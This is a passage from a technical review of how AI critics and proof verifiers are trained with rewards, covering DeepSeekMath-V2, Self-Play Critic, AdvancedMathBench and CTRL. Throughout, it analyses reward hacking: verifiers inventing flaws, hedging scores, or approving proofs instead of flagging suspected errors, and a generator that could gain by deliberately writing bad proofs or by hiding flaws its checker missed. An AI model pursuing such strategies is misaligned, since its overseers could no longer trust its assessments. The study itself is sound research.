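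Training with only one kind of critic worked worse. Wang, Li and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to recheck its own answers to MATH problems. After training with both critics, rechecking raised the model's accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the model without the game. Rechecking lowered accuracy by 0.5 points after training with only the helpful critic, and by 3.0 after training with only the misleading one. The researchers suggest that a solver trained with one kind of critic may learn to trust all criticism or ignore it all. Those habits resemble a critic's two ways of gaming its reward. Mixing helpful and misleading criticism discourages them, much as mixing correct and wrong steps does in SPC.

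The game also made the solver better at judging individual steps. On steps from MATH500 solutions, which GPT-4o rather than people labeled as right or wrong, its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 67.5% and its F1 score from 64.4 to 71.4. If half of the steps were wrong, these figures imply that the model judged about 81% of one kind of step correctly both before and after training, and improved from about 30% to about 54% on the other kind. The paper doesn't specify whether right or wrong steps count as "positive" in the F1 score, so the game may have nearly doubled the share of wrong steps the model caught, or left that share unchanged and made the model less likely to flag correct steps.

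## DeepSeekMath-V2, which checks whether reported flaws exist

Self-Play Critic's reward did not depend on the critic's reasons, but the team could use final answers to tell which steps were wrong. Many proofs, however, have no final answer. Good and bad attempts to prove a statement both end with that statement, so any error must be in the argument leading to it.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to check such proofs. The verifier lists the flaws it finds and gives the proof a score. A second model, the meta-verifier, checks whether those flaws exist, and its grade forms part of the verifier's reward.

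### A score for every proof

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, favouring olympiad problems that ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and full of errors. The errors were therefore natural ones. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
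- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap

The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. Its first reward was

format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

where format is 1 if the critique contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that scores a fatally flawed proof 0.5 gets half the reward, and one that scores it 1 gets nothing.

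Partial credit gives the verifier a safe answer that a right-or-wrong reward would not. A verifier that scored every proof 0.5 would never earn a reward below 0.5. If the three scores were equally common among the proofs, its reward would average 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a verifier that approved everything.

### The right score for an invented reason

This reward also has a more serious loophole, because it depends on the score and ignores the flaws listed above it. Take the problem of proving that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Suppose a model writes:

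"Since (x − 1)² is never negative, x² + 1 ≥ 2x. Dividing by x, which is positive, gives x + 1/x ≥ 2. At x = 1, both sides equal 2."

The inequality is proved correctly, but the last sentence shows only that equality holds at x = 1, not that it fails everywhere else. Suppose an expert gives the proof 0.5, and three critiques come back:

- Critique A objects that the proof does not rule out equality at other values of x, and gives it 0.5.
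- Critique B objects that x² + 1 ≥ 2x does not follow from the first claim, and gives it 0.5. The objection is false, because (x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1.
- Critique C finds no flaws and gives it 1.

Under the first reward, A and B both earn 1, so training would strengthen B's habit of making up an objection as much as A's habit of finding the real one. Models reach right verdicts for wrong reasons often enough to matter. In *AdvancedMathBench*, the share of invalid proofs that models were credited with rejecting fell by an average of 12.3 points when their reasons also had to match experts' notes.

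Shao and colleagues repaired the reward in three stages. They first trained a verifier with the reward above. Mathematicians then graded its critiques 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. Finally, they trained the verifier with a new reward:

format × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

Under its instructions, the meta-verifier gives a critique 0 if every reported flaw is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all the reported flaws are real, the critique gets 1, or 0.5 if it is inaccurately worded or the score it gives the proof doesn't fit the flaws it found. Missed flaws don't count against the critique, so one that reports nothing wrong is considered reasonable even when the proof has obvious errors. The table applies both rewards to the example, assuming the meta-verifier grades correctly.

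| Critique | Score given | First reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: real flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: approval | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The new reward closes the loophole and removes most of the benefit of always answering 0.5, because the verifier must now support that score with a real flaw. But it also reverses the order of B and C, so a verifier that can't find the real flaw now earns more by approving the proof than by inventing a flaw.

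The same shift applies to flaws that the verifier only suspects. Let q be the chance that a suspected minor flaw is real, and assume that the proof is otherwise perfect. Approving the proof earns 0.5 if the flaw is real and 1 if it isn't, an average of 1 − q/2 under either reward. Reporting the flaw used to earn 1 if it was real and 0.5 if it wasn't, so reporting was better when q was above 1/2. Under the new reward, reporting a flaw that isn't real earns nothing, so reporting earns q on average and is better only when q is above 2/3. For a suspected fatal flaw, the threshold stays at 1/2, because wrongly giving a proof a score of 0 already earned nothing. The new reward therefore discourages reports of doubtful minor flaws, but the verifier may also let more real ones pass.

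Multiplying the rewards may also slow learning. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to find errors in images. They noted that when a verdict gets zero reward, the product is zero regardless of the explanation's quality. A weak verifier then learns little about explanations until its verdicts improve. They got better results by training verdicts and explanations as separate tasks. This should be less of a problem for DeepSeek's verifier, whose score reward is zero only when the score is off by a full point.

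Zhang and colleagues also worried that a verifier could learn to exploit a meta-verifier that is itself a model. They had their verifier draw a box around the faulty part of the image, so that a program could measure its overlap with the correct box. This worked about as well as having a model compare written explanations. A box can't mark a case that is missing from a proof, and DeepSeek had no reference critique to compare with, so it had to rely on a model's judgement.

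### What the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 measures

On proofs not used in training, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. Since a wholly unfounded critique gets 0, at most 15% of the first verifier's critiques were wholly unfounded, and at most 4% of the later verifier's were. The figures for critiques that reported a flaw must be worse, because approvals get full marks almost automatically. If half of the critiques were approvals with a grade of 1, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

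However, the meta-verifier did this grading, and the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's grades. Some of the gain could come from critiques that earn higher grades without being more accurate. The meta-verifier had learned from experts' grades of the first verifier's critiques, so it may be less reliable on critiques the verifier wrote after more training. The meta-verifier was meant to close a loophole in the verifier's reward, but its own reward has the same loophole, since it earned full reward for predicting the expert's grade, whatever reasons it gave. This does less harm here because only the meta-verifier's grade enters the verifier's reward.

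Independent mathematicians could settle the question fairly cheaply by grading critiques from the verifiers before and after the change, without knowing which verifier wrote each critique. DeepSeek had already paid experts for this kind of grading to train the meta-verifier.

Such a test should also count missed flaws, which the meta-verifier's grade doesn't measure. The unchanged scoring accuracy is reassuring, since a verifier that stopped reporting real flaws would usually give less accurate scores. But accuracy can stay the same when a verifier misses more flaws and raises fewer false alarms, and a verifier that names only one of two fatal errors still gives the right score.

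Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built test data that would suit this purpose. They made 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions by inserting errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error so that the solution would lose a set number of points. Two experts graded the solutions with an agreement of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of 14 language models reached an agreement of 0.53 with the experts when grading without a reference solution or marking scheme, as DeepSeek's verifier does. Ospanov and colleagues compared only grades, but they know where they put each error, so the same solutions could be used to test whether a critique names it. The usual caution about inserted errors applies, and a fuller test would add natural errors from several generators.

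### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to score each proof. The team first helped them by running the verifier several times on a proof and showing them the flaws it reported. They then noticed that the experts were mostly checking complaints, the job they had trained the meta-verifier to do, and automated the whole process:

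1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a new proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes several assessments. The critique counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. The program looks at the critiques that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no critique holds up, or none reported a flaw, the label is 1.
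5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose a proof receives eight critiques, the meta-verifier assesses each complaint five times, and the lowest score becomes the label only if at least two critiques giving that score are valid. Five critiques approve the proof, one gives it 0.5, and two give it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both critiques that gave 0, the label is 0. If it confirms only one of them, the proof is sent to an expert or discarded. If it confirms none of the three complaints, the label is 1.

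The method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. To find the gap in the proof about x + 1/x, a reader has to examine every line and notice what is missing. Someone who has read critique A only needs to check whether the proof argues that equality fails elsewhere. Critique B is just as easy to refute by expanding one square. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* reports experiments with people and models that support the general claim, and extends it to critiques of critiques of critiques. Shao and colleagues also say that models need fewer examples to learn meta-verification than verification.

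In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels completely. The team says quality checks found good agreement with experts, but gives no figures.

Confirming a reported flaw may be easy, but the process can't confirm that a proof has no flaws, so it treats the absence of a confirmed complaint as evidence of correctness. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a single critique is to catch a flaw. If each critique had an independent 10% chance, eight would all miss the flaw 43% of the time, and 64 would all miss it about 0.12% of the time. More critiques don't help with a flaw that the verifier never recognises. A flawed proof can also get the label 1 if a critique reports the flaw but the meta-verifier votes it down.

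The mistake then enters the training data. If the next verifier finds a fatal flaw in a proof labelled 1 and scores the proof 0, it receives no reward, whereas it would receive full reward for approving the proof. Training would gradually teach it to overlook that kind of flaw. The meta-verifier may not be much of a safeguard, because DeepSeek trained the improved verifier both to grade proofs and to check reported flaws, and the same model probably has some of the same blind spots in both tasks.

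A later study, *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), estimates how often unanimous approval is wrong. People checked a sample of proofs in university subjects such as topology and probability. They found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that a model had called error-free in all eight votes, and in 30.2% of those with one dissenting vote. A single objection is therefore worth taking seriously even when the other seven checks pass.

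*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on DeepSeek's approach, whose verifiers unanimously accepted 25 proofs. Of these, 23 were fully correct, one had a trivial slip, and one relied on a false claim about rearranging columns and reached a conclusion that a counterexample disproved. Three versions of the same base model had each judged this last proof eight times, and all 24 judgements gave it full marks.

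Adding models from other companies might not be enough either. When the same system entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its internal grading put its total at about 32 points out of 42. A separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave about the same total. The official graders gave it 30, and the whole difference came from two problems that both sets of models had graded too generously.

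### Rewarding the generator for admitting errors

DeepSeek used the verifier's score as the reward for a generator that writes proofs. When the team asked this generator to write a proof and then evaluate it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct, even when the verifier could easily find flaws. This was probably because the reward depended only on the proof, so the generator gained nothing by admitting an error.

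The team therefore had the generator end each response with a critique of its own proof, in the verifier's format, and changed the reward to

format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward)

The verifier provides the proof score. The self-assessment reward is the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, as in the verifier's training, except that the generator's score for itself must match the verifier's score instead of an expert's. The prompt also includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

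The next table gives the reward for several responses. It assumes that the generator describes real flaws when it admits to any.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | From the proof | From the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flaws, score 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Admits the flaw, score 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | No flaws, score 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
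| 0 | Admits the flaw, score 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | No flaws, score 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the generator submits a failed proof but describes its flaws honestly, it receives a reward of 0.24 instead of 0. A correct proof receives much more, so the generator gets the highest reward by finding and fixing flaws before it submits.

The weights can reward the generator more for deliberately writing a bad proof than for attempting a good one. Suppose it solves a problem correctly 10% of the time, makes a fatal error otherwise, and can't tell which it has done. Claiming success every time earns 0.10 on average, while writing an obviously broken proof and admitting it earns 0.24. Shao and colleagues do not report that the generator learned to do this, but a larger weight on self-assessment would have strengthened the incentive.

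This reward teaches the generator to admit flaws only if the verifier would find them too. Suppose the generator detects a minor flaw that the verifier has missed. If it leaves the flaw out and scores itself 1, its reward is 1. If it reports the flaw and scores itself 0.5, its score no longer matches the verifier's, and its reward falls to 0.88 even if the meta-verifier confirms the flaw. Reporting a fatal flaw that the verifier missed, with a self-score of 0, would reduce the reward to 0.76.

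The trained generator seems able to rank its own work. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, it wrote and revised proofs in 32 separate attempts per problem. The proofs it marked highest scored well above the average attempt. The verifier supplied those scores too, so this result shows that the generator had learned to agree with the verifier, as it was rewarded for doing.

### What the contest results show

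The contest proofs are the strongest evidence in the paper because people graded them. The trained model now acted as both generator and verifier. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, paired each with eight critiques, preferably ones that reported flaws, and used each pair to write a revised proof. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks, a strict rule that later work calls pessimistic verification. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost at up to $3,000 a problem.

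Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. The system reached gold-medal level at both olympiads, solving five of six problems at IMO 2025 and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

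The results show that the verifier's scores and critiques were informative about olympiad proofs, because this search would have been useless if the verifier could not distinguish good proofs from bad ones. Shao and colleagues also report that the proofs for fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems the generator usually identified the real flaws in its own work.

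The results are weaker evidence about meta-verification. The team did not enter a second system trained without it, so a strong generator, a large search and the original score reward may account for most of the success. The contests also cannot reveal false alarms, because if one critique out of 64 wrongly rejects a correct proof, the search just continues and uses more compute.

Moshkov and colleagues measured false alarms on 300 mostly difficult proofs from their own search, using the jury of outside models to decide which were correct. Their system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks. This rule let through 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 12 of the 16 judgements reduced the rejected correct proofs to 30.9%, but let through 25.4% of the wrong ones. The strict rule is reasonable in a search, because a wrongly rejected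 proof can still be revised, whereas a wrongly accepted one ends the search. It would exhaust human readers who used the verifier as a critic, because they would have to deal with objections to four out of five correct proofs.

Repeated revision may also remove only the errors that the verifier detects, since each round changes the proof in response to the flaws it reports. Dang and colleagues call this outcome a "cognitive well". They cite an earlier system by Huang and Yang, which used a general model with no special training to grade its own solutions. On 28 of 30 hard problems, the system produced a solution that received full marks five times in a row, but most of these solutions were wrong. Dang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek checks each proof 64 times to avoid this problem. They instead take a doubtful claim out of the proof and ask one fresh copy of the model to prove it and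 another to disprove it.

A later DeepSeek model scored DeepSeek's proofs higher than human experts did. On the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof tasks, experts gave the proofs 61.9%. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model grade each proof 64 times, and its average was 73.8%. When they gave zero to any proof that received a zero in at least one of the 64 gradings, the score fell to 57.7%, much closer to the experts' figure. They chose this rule after seeing the gap, but the result fits the other studies, where a lone objection was often right.

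AI systems have since far exceeded these scores. By March 2026, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia had reached 91.9% on the same 30 problems, and *QED-Nano* (2026) reported that a far smaller model with a suitable search procedure matched or exceeded DeepSeekMath-V2.

Several systems reuse parts of the design. DeepSeek built its techniques into a more general model released days later, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model's proofs reached gold level at IMO 2025 and the 2025 China Mathematical Olympiad. Yang and colleagues used the cycle of writing, checking and revising for a much smaller model, which solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. Moshkov and colleagues used largely the same rewards to train one of the three models in their IMO 2026 system, but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. Separate runs of their models checked the proofs, so the search did not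 depend on a generator assessing its own proof accurately. The system scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold.

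## A verifier for graduate-level proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* trained a verifier for undergraduate and doctoral mathematics using a meta-verifier that was given human experts' notes on each proof. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had to determine whether a reported flaw existed without such notes. The paper also tested how well general models judge such proofs, and most approved far too many flawed ones.

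### Fatal and recoverable errors

VerifierBench, the test for verifiers, contains 888 proofs that language models wrote while trying to solve the problems, so the errors are natural. For each proof, experts recorded the first *fatal* error, which breaks the whole argument, and any earlier *recoverable* errors, which a small correction would fix. They also explained what was wrong.

One proof is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It uses calculus to derive a condition that any shortest curve must meet, shows that only circles meet it, and concludes in step 9 that the circle is shortest. The error in step 9 is fatal because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. Step 5 contains a recoverable error, a mix-up between two sign conventions for curvature.

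VerifierBench counts a proof as valid only if it has neither kind of error. A model that approves a proof whose only fault is a sign slip therefore misses a flaw, although many readers would approve the proof too. The experts also saw models' assessments of each proof. They were told not to trust these assessments, but seeing them may have led the experts to overlook some of the flaws that the models overlooked.

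### How general models judge the proofs

The table shows the verdicts of three general models, whose reasons were not checked. *Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, as in ProcessBench.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.2 |

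Claude Opus 4.8 approved nearly every valid proof, but also 62% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught many more flaws but rejected more than a fifth of the valid proofs.

The team sorted GPT-5.5's mistakes by type. In 94 of its 95 false alarms, it was too strict, for example objecting to a routine step that mathematicians normally leave out. Yet the flaw it missed most often, in 51 of 112 cases, was an important claim that the proof asserted without justification. Making the model stricter or more lenient overall can't fix both problems, because it demanded details the experts did not need and overlooked gaps they considered serious. Another 11 missed flaws were wrong cross-references within a proof, which few readers would consider grounds for rejecting it.

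GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of the valid proofs in a set of 91 proofs for doctoral-level problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99%. Eleven models also wrote proofs for the same problems. Models that were better at writing proofs tended to earn more credit for rejecting flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), but they also tended to accept fewer valid proofs (a correlation of −0.49). Skill at proving probably helps a model find errors, much as practice at solving problems helped GenRM, but some of the first correlation may exist because better provers are stricter with all proofs.

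All of these models did worse when their reasons counted too. A second model compared each critique with the experts' notes, and the best balanced F1 was 65.1, compared with 76.0 for GPT-5.5 on verdicts alone. The average drop of 12.3 points in credit for rejecting flawed proofs, mentioned in the previous section, understates how often the reasons fell short, because a rejection with a poor reason still earned half credit. If every inadequate critique had lost half a point, the drop would mean that models wrote inadequate critiques for about 25% of the flawed proofs. Some lost only a quarter of a point, so the true share was probably higher.

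*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to recent competition problems. Their accuracy, averaged over valid and flawed solutions, was 81% to 86%. By the same measure, GPT-5.5 scores 76% on VerifierBench, but the proofs differ too much for a direct comparison. The average also can't show whether a model leans towards approval.

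### Training on the experts' notes

The team started with Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters and a strong lean towards approval. On VerifierBench, it had rejected only 17 valid proofs but missed the errors in 251 flawed ones. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on about 2,000 expert annotations. The meta-verifier compared each critique with the notes and set the reward. For the proof about the circle, the rewards would be:

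- 1 for correctly explaining the errors in steps 5 and 9
- 0.75 for explaining the fatal error in step 9 but missing the slip in step 5
- 0.5 for rejecting the proof only because of step 5, or because of an invented flaw
- 0 for approving the proof

A valid proof earns the verifier 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

Because the meta-verifier has the notes, it doesn't need to find the error or even understand the whole proof, and it is instructed not to grade the proof again. The team used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that was the weakest of the 11 at writing the doctoral-level proofs. However, this reward works only on proofs that experts have already annotated, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier could help label new ones. A critique can also lose reward for finding an error that the experts missed.

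The reward also gives half credit for rejecting a flawed proof with a made-up reason, whereas DeepSeek's gave no credit for invented flaws. Suppose the verifier assigns probability q to a proof being flawed but cannot locate the flaw. Approving the proof earns 1 − q on average, and rejecting it with a made-up reason earns q/2, so rejection earns more when q is above 2/3. If three-quarters of the training proofs were flawed, a verifier that rejected everything with made-up reasons would average 0.375, while one that approved everything would average 0.25.

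After the team added annotated difficult proofs, most of them flawed, to the training data, the verifier rejected too many proofs. The team then added about 1,200 repaired proofs as examples of valid work. The table shows how each change affected the verifier's performance on 94 VerifierBench proofs kept out of training, based only on its verdicts.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
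|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward from the meta-verifier | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With the extra annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With the repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| *GPT-5.5, for comparison* | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| *DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison* | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |

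Adding the two percentages in each row helps to separate skill from a bias towards either verdict, since always approving, always rejecting and guessing all total 100. The total rose only from 128 before training to 137 with the extra annotations, so up to that point the verifier had mostly become stricter. The repaired proofs raised the total to 158. They did more than undo the strictness, because acceptance of valid proofs rose by 24.6 points while rejection of flawed ones fell by only 2.8.

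This may be because a repaired proof keeps much of the wording of a flawed one, so a verifier trained on both can't rely on style and has to check the argument. But repairs may also leave recognisable traces, as planted errors can, and the verifier could learn to approve anything that looks repaired. The held-out result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, provided the valid proofs in the test were original rather than repaired.

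The evidence for the meta-verifier is weaker. Its reward raised the share of flawed proofs rejected by 4.8 points over a reward for the verdict alone, a difference of only two or three proofs in this test. But the meta-verifier was mainly meant to improve the verifier's reasons, which this comparison didn't grade.

Some of the verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 may come from learning what these experts considered a flaw. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms concerned how much detail a proof needs, and a model can learn that standard from 2,000 annotations without getting better at mathematics. The team's verifier also receives a reference solution when it grades new proofs for the benchmark, while the general models were tested on VerifierBench without one. The comparison in the table is fair only if all the models had the same material.

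*LeanPRM* is another example of how much the labelling standard may matter. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each step of a proof in ordinary prose and in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. After a second model filtered out failures caused by syntax, Lean's result on each formal step became the label for the prose version. With the same amount of training, a small verifier trained on these labels beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels by 9.7 points on Hard2Verify but lost to it by 8.1 on ProcessBench. The researchers suspect that the loss came from different rules about missing justifications, but they did not test this.

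The PRM800K verifier also accepted about 79% of the proofs in a set of olympiad attempts, although human graders had marked only about 30% of them fully correct. Training a verifier on human labels therefore doesn't stop it from accepting too many proofs if the labels come from short solutions with final answers.

### Why eight passes are not eight opinions

The eight-pass rule in the table is a form of *pessimistic verification*, in which a single objection is enough to reject a proof. Systems such as DeepSeek's had already used versions of the rule when Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested it as a standalone method in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*.

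The case for it is simple arithmetic. Suppose each pass catches a flaw 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a valid proof 3% of the time. If the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of eight catches the flaw is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

and the chance that at least one wrongly objects to a valid proof is

1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%

A majority vote would find the flaw much less often, because five or more of the eight passes would flag it only about 6% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, majority voting made almost no difference, while the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added passes.

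The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With at most seven checks per proof, it raised the share of flawed olympiad proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but the share of valid proofs the model accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

Real passes are far from independent. If the *AdvancedMathBench* verifier's results without the rule represent a single pass, eight independent passes would have caught practically every flaw but accepted only 19% of the valid proofs. The eight actual passes caught 85.0% of the flaws and accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs. They mostly agreed, which limited both the gain in flaws caught and the loss of valid proofs.

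The passes agree because the same model checks the same text each time. If the model hasn't learned that a theorem requires a continuous function, it will probably overlook a missing continuity condition on every pass. Suppose each pass has a 60% chance of catching each flaw in one half of the flaws and no chance of catching the rest. Each pass still catches 30% of all flaws on average, but eight passes catch only about 50%, instead of the 94% they would catch if every flaw had a 30% chance of being caught on each pass. Further passes add almost nothing.

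Using different models helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In the *LeanPRM* experiments, the four commercial models each mislabelled at least one step in roughly 20% to 28% of 200 test proofs. With independent mistakes, all four would have failed on the same proof less than once in the whole set, but they failed together on 26. Some proofs are harder, and some of the 26 shared failures depend on the benchmark's conventions, such as marking the last step wrong when a proof stops early. Some labels may also be wrong. When Claude Opus 5 checked 60 steps from the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 26 of the 60 sound.

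Labeling errors can also inflate the measured false-alarm rate. Huang and colleagues read a sample of cases in which a model had rejected a proof labeled valid. Of Gemini 3 Pro's 10 objections, 8 identified a critical error that the original graders had missed. Of GPT-5's 20, 9 identified critical errors and another 9 identified minor ones. But 18 of 20 objections from a smaller Qwen model were nonsense. The reviewers knew what each model had objected to, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Still, the contrast between models suggests that the rule suits a strong verifier much better than one that often invents flaws.

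A verifier can also work without requiring unanimous approval if it has better information. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland et al., 2026) accepts a proof in theoretical computer science if at least three of four checks by a cheap Gemini model approve it. The checks can compare the proof with the published one. They agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, although the team seems to have tuned the prompt on the same proofs.

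### Confirming each suspected flaw

Another way to limit false alarms is to investigate each objection before rejecting the proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested such a procedure on 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a set of research-level problems. Experts had established that 11 were valid and 10 were not.

Sun's procedure uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without any further training:

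1. The agent divides the proof into small steps and marks each one as open.
2. It tries to write out each step in more detail, listing what the step takes from the proof and what it takes from outside. Every outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source.
3. If the expanded step holds up, the agent marks it as verified. It can mark a step as flawed only if it can point to something specific, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem.
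4. The agent then investigates the suspected flaw again. If the problem is only an unstated convention or a quibble over wording, the step becomes open again.
5. The procedure accepts the proof if every step is verified. It rejects the proof if a flaw survives the second look, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

The table gives averages over three runs. A rejection counted as correct only if the model also identified a faulty step.

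| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, judging the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex, judging the whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Codex, with Sun's procedure | 8 | 10 |

The models that judged a whole proof at once accepted some flawed proofs and rejected some valid ones. Sun's procedure found a real error in each of the 10 flawed proofs but failed to accept 3 valid ones, each time because of an unstated convention. Two of those 3 proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated conditions allowed to be zero but specialists in the field assume are positive.

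The sample is so small that a method that misses a quarter of all flaws would still catch 10 out of 10 about 6% of the time. The simpler sentence-by-sentence check and the full procedure each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so the results don't show that confirming flaws improves overall accuracy. Leaked answers are another concern. Sun discarded any run if FirstProof appeared in the logs, but also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked only to look for flaws and gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini may have trained on public discussion of the problems.

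Evidence from a larger set of proofs supports checking step by step. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 break proofs into small inferences and translate suspicious ones into Lean. The system relies on Lean's result only if the translation still expresses the original claim. On 200 university-level proofs, it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 84.5% of cases, compared with 75.0% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. Like Sun's method, this uses more computation and changes how a model works through a proof without changing the model itself.

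Researchers can also train the part of the system that confirms flaws. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a proposer suggests possible errors and a separate validator judges whether each one is real. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports the share of flawed solutions that several methods caught when they could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it was weak relative to the problems.

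| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | FirstProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Votes from 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Proposer and validator | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could stay within the limit only by approving everything. Voting does better here than in Huang and colleagues' tests because the number of objections needed to reject a proof can vary, rather than always being a majority. The researchers chose the best cut-offs for voting and for the proposer-validator method using the test data, so both would probably do somewhat worse on new proofs.

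Separating the proposer from the validator helped on all three sets, but training the validator helped on only two. Training added 19.2 points on the Putnam problems, the set closest to the training data, which included other solutions from the team's Putnam collection. On FirstProof, which the team had left out of training, the gain was 4.3 points, or two or three of the 59 flawed proofs. On Hard2Verify, the trained validator did slightly worse.

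## Rewarding critics for the corrections that follow

The proof verifiers learned from experts' scores and notes, and Self-Play Critic learned from errors that its opponent planted in a known step. A critic can also learn without anyone identifying a flaw. The generator revises its answer after reading the critique, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is better. In code and mathematics, a program can check the revision, so nobody has to grade the critique.

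### Code that passes its tests after a critique

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL in this way on 18,820 programming problems. The critic and the generator started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and only the critic changed during training. The critic analyses the code, suggests improvements and ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", but is instructed not to write the solution itself.

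Training had two stages:

1. The generator wrote a solution, and a program ran it against tests and turned the result into a hint. If the code failed some tests, the hint gave an input with the expected and actual outputs. If it failed all of them, the hint recommended starting again. The model wrote a critique with the hint in view, and the critic then learned to write such critiques without the hint.
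2. The critic wrote eight critiques of the same solution, and the generator revised the solution once for each. A critique earned 1 if its revision passed every test and 0 if not. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the group.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all solutions.

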